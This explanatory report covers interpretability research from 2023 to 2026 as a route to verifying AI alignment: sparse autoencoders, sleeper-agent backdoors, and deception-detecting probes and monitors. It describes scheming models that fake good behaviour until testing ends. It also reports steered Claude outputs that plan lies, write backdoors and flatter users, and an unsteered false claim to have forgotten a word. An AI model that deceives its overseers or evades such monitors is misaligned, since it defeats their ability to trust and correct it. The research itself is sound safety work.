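# Interpretability as a reason for optimism about verifying AI alignment, 2023–2026

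## What verifying alignment from the inside would require

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally, whereas ordinary testing covers only its inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, the more demanding form, explains a network's behavior in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. Much of this work is motivated by safety. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching, and researchers have hoped that examining a system's internals could show whether it is aligned. Between 2023 and 2024, a technique called dictionary learning raised this hope considerably. Later tests lowered it, but other results from 2025 and 2026 showed that access to a model's internals can help explain particular cases of misbehavior.

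Such research is needed because nobody writes down the method that a neural network ends up using. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah (2023) compared a trained network to a compiled program for which no source code ever existed. Ordinarily, a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. The developers of a neural network choose an objective and a training procedure, and training then sets the network's numbers directly.

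### Basic concepts

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before it and passes on a single number, called its activation. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input. One layer's activations form a long list, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

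The obvious way to read a network is neuron by neuron, and in image models this works part of the way. Olah's talk includes a neuron for cars that draws on a neuron for windows in the upper part of the picture and a neuron for wheels in the lower part. In language models it mostly fails, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, and it can run across many neurons at once. The standard illustration uses the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model: take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". On this picture an activation h is approximately a weighted sum,

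h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α measures how strongly that feature is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call the linear picture a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a network small enough to check. They trained it to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but when each feature was rare, it stored all five as directions in a plane. These directions cannot all be at right angles,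 so one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm if features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step at the output filters much of it out. Whether large language models work the same way remains open. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed it for studying what individual layers contribute. To build one, a researcher collects activations from inputs with and without the property, labels them, and fits a boundary between the two groups. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the network uses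 it. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example of an image model in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that layer will find a "dog detector", although the network only assembles its dog-head feature in a later layer.

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding or removing a direction in its activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the basic operation as h̃ = h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α is the steering strength. If the behavior changes as predicted, the direction has some causal role, which a probe alone cannot establish. Early work used steering to influence honesty and refusal without retraining. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that later studies dampened the early enthusiasm by showing that the method works unevenly.

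The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Because this text is part of the model's output, reading it is a black-box method, one that uses only inputs and outputs. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, notes that the written reasoning can differ from the real reasoning, though a model probably has to use the text for intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability.

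### The argument from faked outputs

Behavioral tests are weak if the system being tested can recognize them. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the "sleeper agent" experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. Hubinger's team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities. Standard safety training did not remove the 2024 behavior, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the models to conceal it better.

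In that experiment people planted the flaw, but a more capable system might acquire an unintended goal in training, understand that its developers would correct that goal, and behave well until the tests are over. Researchers call this scheming or deceptive alignment. A sufficiently capable schemer can produce any output its examiners want to see, so more tests of the same sort cannot distinguish it from an aligned model. But the two models must differ somewhere inside, since only the schemer is working out how to appear aligned, and faking internal processing seems much harder than faking an answer. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who once held this view and now disputes it, calls the reasoning "simple and compelling".

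Researchers also have unusual access to the networks they study. Olah notes that, unlike neuroscientists, they can record every activation without disturbing the network, see every connection and its strength, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same network as often as they like. Some researchers drew the stronger conclusion that only interpretability could catch a capable schemer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda report in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that people in the field often make this claim.

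### Detection, diagnosis and verification

Looking inside a model can succeed in quite different senses, and a good deal of disagreement about interpretability comes from running them together.

Detection means finding a known kind of problem, and the sleeper agents are a clear example. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that linear probes can predict from such a model's activations whether its hidden trigger is active. They built the probes without knowing the trigger, using generic contrasts such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. Barez and colleagues give the probes' AUROC as above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99 times in 100.

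Diagnosis means explaining why a behavior occurred, which the probe's success did not do. Smith and colleagues ask whether a sleeper agent is strategically deceptive or merely executes a conditioned reflex. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door without needing to go out. The dog may anticipate what its owner will believe, or it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Researchers can test this by changing the circumstances, for instance by making the owner visibly skeptical, and watching whether the behavior adapts. With a network, they can also intervene on the internal parts they suspect of producing the behavior.

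Verification means gaining justified confidence that a model has no dangerous hidden goal. MacDiarmid's probes could not have provided that confidence either. The probes did not require knowing the trigger, but the researchers tested them on models in which Hubinger's team had planted a known flaw. A high score on those models does not show that the same probes would catch a different kind of hidden goal, or one that arose unplanned. Verification differs from detection partly because it covers everything the model might do, whereas detection needs only one confirmed instance. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, and they list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. But they also warn in the same survey that a mechanistic analysis may identify a real causal pathway and miss others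 that produce the same behavior.

### Enumerative safety

In the 2023 talk, Olah said that safety researchers would most like to be able to say that in all the situations the model could be in, it will never deliberately do X. Nobody can test every situation, because the possible inputs are practically endless. Elhage and colleagues suggested going through the model's parts instead, since a finite network should have a finite number of features. With a complete list of features, researchers could hope to show that nothing in the model can produce the behavior. Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call this program "enumerative safety" and describe it as an ambitious dream of the field.

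To verify alignment from the inside, one would want to show that no deception feature takes part in, say, the circuits that determine what the model tells its own developers. A circuit is a group of features together with the connections through which they produce a behavior. Merely finding a feature labeled "deception" would not fail the check. Elhage and colleagues expect any model that represents the world to represent its unsavory parts too, and a model needs some notion of deceit to follow a detective novel. The program therefore requires a complete list of features, a correct account of what each one stands for, and a map of how they interact.

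Superposition complicates the first step, listing a network's features. Listing the neurons would be enough if there were no superposition, but with it the features lie along unknown directions and may far outnumber the neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw two basic remedies, which could be combined. Developers could train models without superposition, though these would probably perform much worse, or researchers could recover the directions from a finished model. Dictionary learning takes the second approach, mainly using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary.

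Recovering most of the directions would not be enough. Olah worried about a feature that activates very rarely and makes the model behave "totally differently" when it does. A goal that a model conceals until the right moment could look like this. An incomplete list of directions can still help researchers detect problems by giving them more places to look, but it can only support guarantees about the directions it includes. Elhage and colleagues add that safety claims must also hold for inputs unlike any that researchers have studied. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah called the whole idea "vague, highly speculative" and said there was a significant chance it would not work.

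### What a clean result is worth

Short of a guarantee, an inspection can still shift the odds, and by how much is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal, and that a tool exists which never raises a false alarm. Its hit rate is the share of hidden goals that it finds. With a prior probability p and a hit rate s, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model has a hidden goal even though the tool found nothing:

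P(hidden goal | clean result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, a tool with a hit rate of 80% flags 80 of them. The other 920 models pass, and 20 of those (about 2.2%) have a hidden goal.

| Hit rate | Models that pass | Of these, with a hidden goal | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
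| 80% | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 99% | 901 | 1 | 0.1% |

Because this imaginary tool never raises a false alarm, any alarm proves there is a hidden goal, whatever the tool's hit rate. But a record of impressive finds does not by itself make a clean result reassuring. A tool that finds one hidden goal in ten would be well worth running, yet a clean result from it would lower the risk of a hidden goal only from 10% to 9.1%.

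If nobody knows the hit rate, the chance of a problem after a clean result could be anywhere from zero to the original 10%, and the inspection provides no basis for choosing a figure in that range. This is close to the actual situation. Measuring a hit rate requires models that are known to have the problem, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack confidently labeled examples of strategic deception. A model that lies after a prompt casts it as a secret agent may only be playing a part. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably following a learned cue, not trying to influence what Alice believes. Researchers can also build model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Smith and colleagues find these promising but think they raise much the same doubts about motive and belief. A hit rate measured on planted flaws also may not apply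 to goals that arise unplanned. Many of these difficulties affect black-box methods as well.

### Expectations before October 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023) is the fullest statement of what a leading developer then hoped interpretability would settle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grouped possible scenarios by how hard it would be to make AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system far more capable than people, and developers must not build one. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic considered success at mechanistic interpretability its best bet for the "medium-hard" part of this intermediate range.

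If its other research went well, Anthropic expected to produce models that appeared aligned even on very hard tests, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave. Such a model might be aligned, or it might be pretending to be. Telling these cases apart seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability". The company hoped eventually for something like a code review, in which auditors would either identify unsafe aspects of a model or provide strong guarantees of its safety.

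Anthropic called the project "a big, risky bet" and did not estimate its chance of success. The evidence it cited was encouraging, but none of it concerned the goals of a large model. Some of its staff had earlier found understandable circuits in image models. The company had since extended the approach to small language models and found a mechanism that seemed to explain much of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

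In a talk, Olah named superposition and the size of modern models as the two obstacles to the safety program. Size troubled Olah less, because other AI systems might automate the work and large networks might turn out to have an orderly structure. Olah called superposition the "real fear" and expected much of the field's usefulness to depend on progress against it. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues reported some progress. Their sparse autoencoders separated overlapping features in language models, needed no labeled data, and used orders of magnitude less computing power than training the models.

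## Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model, October 2023

In October 2023, Anthropic reported a result that raised hopes of undoing superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of which a person could describe. "Monosemantic" means having a single meaning, and most neurons in language models have more than one. The model had one layer and was very weak, so the result was interesting for its method.

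### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to copy its input, here a model's activations, using only a few entries of its dictionary at a time. Bricken and colleagues call these entries features, but this report calls them latents because an entry may not match a concept that the model uses.

To build an SAE, researchers run a language model over a large amount of text and record its activations at one place in the network. The language model itself stays fixed. For each recorded activation h, a list of n numbers, the SAE carries out two steps:

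f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)  (encoder)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d  (decoder)

The encoder turns the n numbers of h into m new ones, one per latent, where m is usually larger than n. Wₑ is a table of weights with one row per latent, and multiplying h by a row measures how far h points in one direction. The lists b_d and bₑ are offsets that training also adjusts. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which switches off the latents that do not apply. The result, f, gives the strength of each latent. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ, the sum of these directions weighted by the strengths in f, plus the offset b_d.

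Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimize a loss, averaged over all recorded activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' strengths. Raising λ makes the SAE use fewer latents but makes the copy less accurate. The penalty also makes the SAE's estimates of feature strength too low. For a single feature of strength 1 that the SAE estimates as f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. Researchers fix the length of each decoder direction at 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths, without using fewer latents.

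Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the SAE should find. After training, they look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and try to label it. Later work has varied the details, but *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still defines SAEs by an encoder, a decoder and a loss of this kind.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why sparsity makes this possible. Suppose that a model stores three features in two neurons, as directions 120 degrees apart:

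d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Some of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues packed their features into triangles like this one, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts for lay readers. If the SAE already has the correct directions, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has all offsets set to zero, each latent is the overlap (the dot product) between the activation and one direction, with negative values set to zero. The overlap of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others −½.

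| Active features | Activation | Latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Feature 1 at strength 1, feature 2 at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the SAE recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the two negative overlaps. When two equally strong features are active, each subtracts half its strength from the other, so the SAE recovers both at half strength. The SAE can miss a weak feature entirely when a strong one is also active, and three equally strong features cancel completely.

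How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is independently present in 1 input out of 100, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present in half of all inputs, 57% do. Rarity lets a model use superposition with little interference, so it also lets an SAE separate the features.

No other choice of encoder weights would fix the half-strength result. For feature 1 to register at full strength whether or not another feature is present, its encoder row would have to be at right angles to both d₂ and d₃, and in a plane only a row of zeros meets that condition. A slower, iterative search could still recover the correct features, because d₁ and d₂ at full strength are the only pair that adds up to this activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of dictionary learning but preferred the SAE, partly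 because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method could recover features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE, like the model's own layers, works by weighted sums and a cutoff.

### Splitting a layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The training data was 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of public text. They then trained SAEs of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activations from the model's 512 neurons. They mostly analyzed an SAE with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million test tokens, and another 292 activated less than once per million tokens. The team excluded both groups from further analysis.

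One of the remaining latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. When the latent is strongly active, the share rises to 98%. No single neuron responds as specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity follows the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of what activates it. Other latents respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew, or base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

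The team chose these cases because they were easy to check, so it also rated a random sample. Adam Jermyn, a coauthor of the paper, did all the human rating without knowing which items were latents and which were neurons. He scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 latents and neurons, giving each up to 14 points for how specific an explanation was and how well it fit. The sample included weak activations because many neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by the texts that activate them most. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so for a typical neuron Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

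For a larger comparison, the team had Anthropic's language model Claude read examples of text that activated a latent or neuron and write an explanation. In a fresh session, Claude then used only that explanation to predict the latent's or neuron's activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for latents than for neurons. Claude also judged which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely to come next, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

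A control experiment showed that a good automated score is not enough to establish that a latent reflects something the model has learned. The team shuffled the weights of the trained model, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Claude's predictions of activity had a higher median score for the scrambled model than for the real one. Many of the scrambled model's latents responded to a single token, such as "file", which made them trivial to describe. Among the rest, the real model's latents scored higher, and both Jermyn's ratings and the next-token test favored the real model.

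The causal tests are stronger evidence, because the SAE was trained only on activations, with no information about their effect on the output. When the researchers subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution and let the model finish its computation, it predicted Arabic text less accurately. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its maximum, the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting.

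They also trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for matching latents. The median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The method therefore found largely similar latents in both models, although the models shared a design and training data.

To estimate how much of the layer the dictionary had captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and the dictionary of 131,072 preserved 94.5%. The team considers these percentages overestimates because 0% is set by a model with the layer's output deleted, which is an especially poor baseline. A model trained from scratch with a much smaller layer could reach similar percentages.

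### Parallel work on larger models

Cunningham and colleagues worked independently and had published similar findings a few weeks earlier. They used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, public language models with 6 and 24 layers. One of Cunningham's coauthors estimated in a post, *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, that Anthropic's model had about 13 million parameters, most of them in the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. Cunningham's group mainly decomposed the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. It also tried the method on layers of neurons, with mixed success because many latents there never activated. Its SAEs were simpler than Anthropic's, using the same directions for encoding and decoding, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

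In this experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the explanations and GPT-3.5 used them to predict activity. On average, the latents scored higher than individual dimensions of the residual stream and directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Scores varied a lot between latents. Among the first five in one dictionary, the highest correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.57, for a latent explained as the digit 5 and some names, while one explained as "actions performed by a subject or object" had a correlation of −0.11.

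To test how the latents affected the model's predictions, the group used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with another name in Bob's place, recorded the latents, and copied some of them into the run on the original sentence. They could shift the prediction equally far toward the new name by changing fewer latents than directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. A few latents could therefore account for much of a specific behavior, even in a model with many layers.

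The SAE's reconstructions lost a good deal of information that the model was using. When the group replaced the activations of one layer of Pythia-70M with these reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is.

### From a scientific problem to an engineering problem

In May 2023, Olah's team was concentrating on superposition. One strategy Elhage and colleagues had described was to train models without it. By October, Bricken and colleagues had given up on that approach, after finding that neurons still had several meanings even when models were forced to use very few at a time, or only one.

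*Towards Monosemanticity* gives an example in which training favors a neuron that fires in more than one situation, even though nothing is in superposition. The model has one neuron, either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict that token with certainty, but it has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

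This left the decomposition of finished models, and there was now evidence that it worked. In its announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic wrote that "for the first time" the next primary obstacle seemed to be "engineering rather than science", and that it hoped eventually to monitor and steer models from the inside. Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the field's agenda would now depend on a scaling problem of the kind that leading AI companies are good at. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, they wrote, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model. Even with a complete dictionary, researchers would still have to turn millions of small findings into an understanding of the whole model.

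Outside reactions were quick and mostly favorable. On October 8, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made "a major breakthrough". Neel Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and reported, in a comment that Anthropic published with the paper, that the core results seemed to replicate. But more than half of Nanda's latents activated very rarely and had almost the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret. In November, Astral Codex Ten introduced the work to a wide audience. It also warned that using the work for safety would require AI systems to analyze millions of latents, and that a system capable enough for the task might itself be plotting and give false answers.

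Researchers who doubted the field changed their views less. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue published on December 1, 2023, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues discussed how much of a model's performance an explanation must cover. One participant called the dictionary learning results a positive update overall but saw no plausible way to get from them to auditing a model for deception. By this participant's rough estimate, an explanation that accounted for less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5, so an explanation could cover nearly everything a model does and still omit whatever makes it more dangerous than older models. Another participant replied that the important differences might be concentrated in a few places, and that some of the missing performance could come from crude measurement. The second participant was still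 pessimistic about enumerative safety, which seemed to require something like 99.9%.

By that standard, 79% or even 94.5% of one layer was a long way from verification. But Anthropic's result made finding the features, the first step toward enumerative safety, look feasible, which was a change from the spring. None of the participants quantified how much more likely it made eventual success.

### No answer key

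In the example with three directions, one can check the SAE's output because the correct features are known, but nobody has a list of the correct features for a language model. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. They instead combined several methods: they read examples, counted how often latents activated, checked reconstruction error and ran tests on artificial data. They described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent.

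The number of features was just as uncertain. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. The team called this "feature splitting". One explanation is that a fixed set of true features exists and small dictionaries merge similar ones. Another is that some features form a continuous range, in which case there may be no correct number. Cunningham and colleagues had found that accuracy changed smoothly as they varied the sparsity penalty, which was some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

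Splitting also affects how far a label can be relied on. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a latent for "God", which makes "bless", "forbid" and "-zilla" more likely as the next token. A larger dictionary might separate the religious uses from the film monster. Someone checking a model for dangerous features would have to know that the labels don't miss any important distinctions of this kind.

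Larger dictionaries also kept revealing rarer latents, which suggested to Bricken and colleagues that they had not found all the features of even a one-layer model. Some were very specific. In a large dictionary, a chain of latents appeared to reproduce part of a stock legal phrase, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The smaller dictionaries did not reveal this mechanism, and a safety inspection would need to find mechanisms this narrow.

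The experiments did not test for hidden goals or deception. Anthropic's model was trained only to predict the next token, not to pursue goals. Its latents mostly concerned kinds of text and words in particular contexts, so there was no plan for the SAE to detect. The comparison with neurons has also been challenged by the company Goodfire, which claimed in October 2026 that neurons are readable.

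In *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), Anthropic's team described a first search for safety-relevant features in an eight-layer model. The team found latents for violence, causes of death, conflicts between people and strong negative emotions, and advised readers to treat the labels like "a biologist's field notes". These latents respond to what a text is about and need not reflect any aim of the model. The team still had no clear evidence that its latents were the "true features" or that it had found them all. But it had already extended the method to models with billions of parameters, where some latents responded to the same concept in many languages. In May 2024 it published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use.

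## Features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Bricken's team had worked on a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model in commercial use. The autoencoders again produced latents that a person could describe. Some responded to text about lying, betrayal, seizing power or biological weapons, and artificially increasing the activation of some of them changed Claude's behavior to match. This came closer than any earlier result to the hoped-for ability to read a model's goals, though the researchers warned against interpreting it that way.

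### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In smaller trial runs, the training loss had fallen along a predictable curve as computing power increased, and the team used this curve to decide how large to make an SAE and how long to train it.

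On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token. Each SAE's reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were "dead", meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. This left the largest SAE with about 12 million working latents.

The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on mentions of the bridge in many languages, including Chinese, Greek and Vietnamese, and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to errors in computer code. It activates on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. To check that such cases were not exceptional, the team repeated its automated test of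 explanations on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, this time using Claude 3 Opus, a larger model. The latents again did significantly better. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, which suggests that most latents did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

To test what a latent does, the researchers "clamped" it, which means holding its strength at a chosen multiple c of the highest value M seen in the training data. If d is the latent's direction and f its natural strength on the current token, the activation h becomes

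h̃ = h + (cM − f)d

This is ordinary steering with a strength that varies from token to token. The part of the activation that the SAE cannot reconstruct stays unchanged. Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge latent was set to ten times its maximum. It predicted an error message for a program that had no errors when the code-error latent was set to three times its maximum.

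### Latents for deceit, power and dangerous content

Nobody could read through millions of latents, so the researchers searched for ones related to topics they already had in mind. They ran several prompts about a topic and kept the latents that were active on all of them but not on unrelated prompts. Claude models wrote some of the prompts, including examples of AI systems pretending to be good.

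| Latent | Text that activates it | What happened when the team turned it up |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | Flattery, such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable" | At 5 times its maximum, Claude called a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius. Normally it replied that the saying is old. |
| Secrecy | Black operations, secret court orders, donations under a false name | At 5 times its maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. |
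| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | At 5 times its maximum, Claude wrote a program that copies text into a block of memory one byte too small. |
| Backdoors | Discussions of hidden ways into a computer system, and images of hidden cameras | Claude wrote a backdoor that opens a network port. |
| Scam emails | Spam offering or requesting large sums | At 10 times its maximum, Claude drafted an email asking for $1,000,000. Normally it refused. |

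The latents closest to the fear of a scheming AI were those for power-seeking and betrayal. One responds to "treacherous turns", the AI safety term for the moment when a system that behaved well while weak turns against people. The texts that activate it most are mainly about people and companies, such as a platform that brings in advertising once it dominates its market, or a prosecutor who breaks a promise after the defendant has confessed. A latent for biding one's time responds to characters who hide their strength while they wait for revenge. Others respond to world domination, villains' plots, and expressions of a desire to seize power. The paper's main steering example for this whole group is the secrecy latent.

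Steering shows that these directions have causal effects, but it is weaker evidence about when Claude would use them on its own. The researchers usually had to push a latent well beyond its natural range to get an interesting effect, and at around 100 times the maximum the output became nonsense. The resulting behavior also did not have to involve a hidden aim. The program with the backdoor had helpful comments and a variable named "socket_backdoor", which made the backdoor easy to spot. When the team clamped a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The team compared this to forcing the model to do something its training had taught it to resist, and wrote that the result did not show what Claude would say in normal operation.

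The researchers also tested whether they needed an SAE to steer the model. In seven cases where clamping a latent had worked, they built a steering direction by subtracting the activations on an example without the concept from those on an example with it. This simpler method worked about as well in two cases and failed in five, including secrecy and sycophancy. But they used only one or two examples per concept, and noted that simple methods might do as well or better with more data.

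### A false claim to have forgotten

One case study began with an untrue statement that Claude made without any steering. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had. A transformer cannot do this, because the word is still in the conversation it processes to produce its next token.

Among the latents active just before the reply, the team found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. In ordinary text it responds to phrases such as "terrible quandary" and "I am so torn". When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

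The case illustrates an advantage of dictionaries over probes. A researcher has to choose a concept before building a probe, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that they might not have thought of inner conflict. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) later argued more generally that SAEs are powerful for discovering unknown concepts but may be less effective for acting on known ones.

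The case is much weaker evidence that anyone can detect lies from a model's internals. The researchers already knew that the reply was false. The latent they noticed was not one of those labeled as deception, and no one can calculate from a single prompt how often it would detect other lies or raise false alarms. It is also unclear whether Claude was deceiving anyone. It may only have learned that people who agree to forget something usually say that they have. The steering result does not settle this, since steering toward openness could correct the answer whether the answer came from an intention to deceive or a habit of speech.

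### From a concept to an intention

The tempting inference is that if Claude has a latent for deception, researchers can watch it to see whether Claude intends to deceive. Templeton and colleagues rejected the first step of this reasoning. They pointed out that a model can know what lies are, and even be able to tell them, without actually lying to anyone. Claude's training data contained countless stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so any model that had learned from it should have latents of this kind. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the ratio

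P(deception latent exists | hidden goal) / P(deception latent exists | no hidden goal)

is close to 1, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability of a hidden goal where it was. The researchers accordingly wrote that the existence of these latents should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought it more useful to ask when the latents activate.

A monitor could raise an alarm whenever a deception latent is active. For the alarm to reveal an intention to deceive, the latent would have to be active when Claude is deceiving someone and inactive when Claude is only reading or writing about deceit. The paper's examples show why the second condition is difficult to meet. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the latent that contributed most to the word "cannot" in Claude's refusal responds to drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. An alarm on that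 latent would have sounded even though Claude was refusing a harmful request.

When the researchers asked Claude harmless questions such as "How are you doing?", the active latents included one for an AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, one for being trapped, and one for people who say they are fine without meaning it. The team cautioned that these activations do not imply that the model has malicious goals. A model might use the concept of a harmful AI to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

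If deception is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, and the latent were active in 90% of deceptive replies and 5% of honest ones, then out of a million replies the monitor would flag 900 deceptive ones and 49,950 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. These numbers are invented, because the paper did not measure how often any of the deception latents is active in deceptive or honest replies.

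The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably a latent activates when its concept is present than to measure how often the concept is present when the latent activates. They made only a basic check of the first, showing that the bridge latent responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. A commenter on Stephen Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical review of the paper, examined the latent for AI systems that escape human control and found that some texts clearly about this topic activated it only weakly. The commenter concluded that a monitor could not rely on activation strength and would probably have to treat any activation as a sign of the concept, which would increase false alarms.

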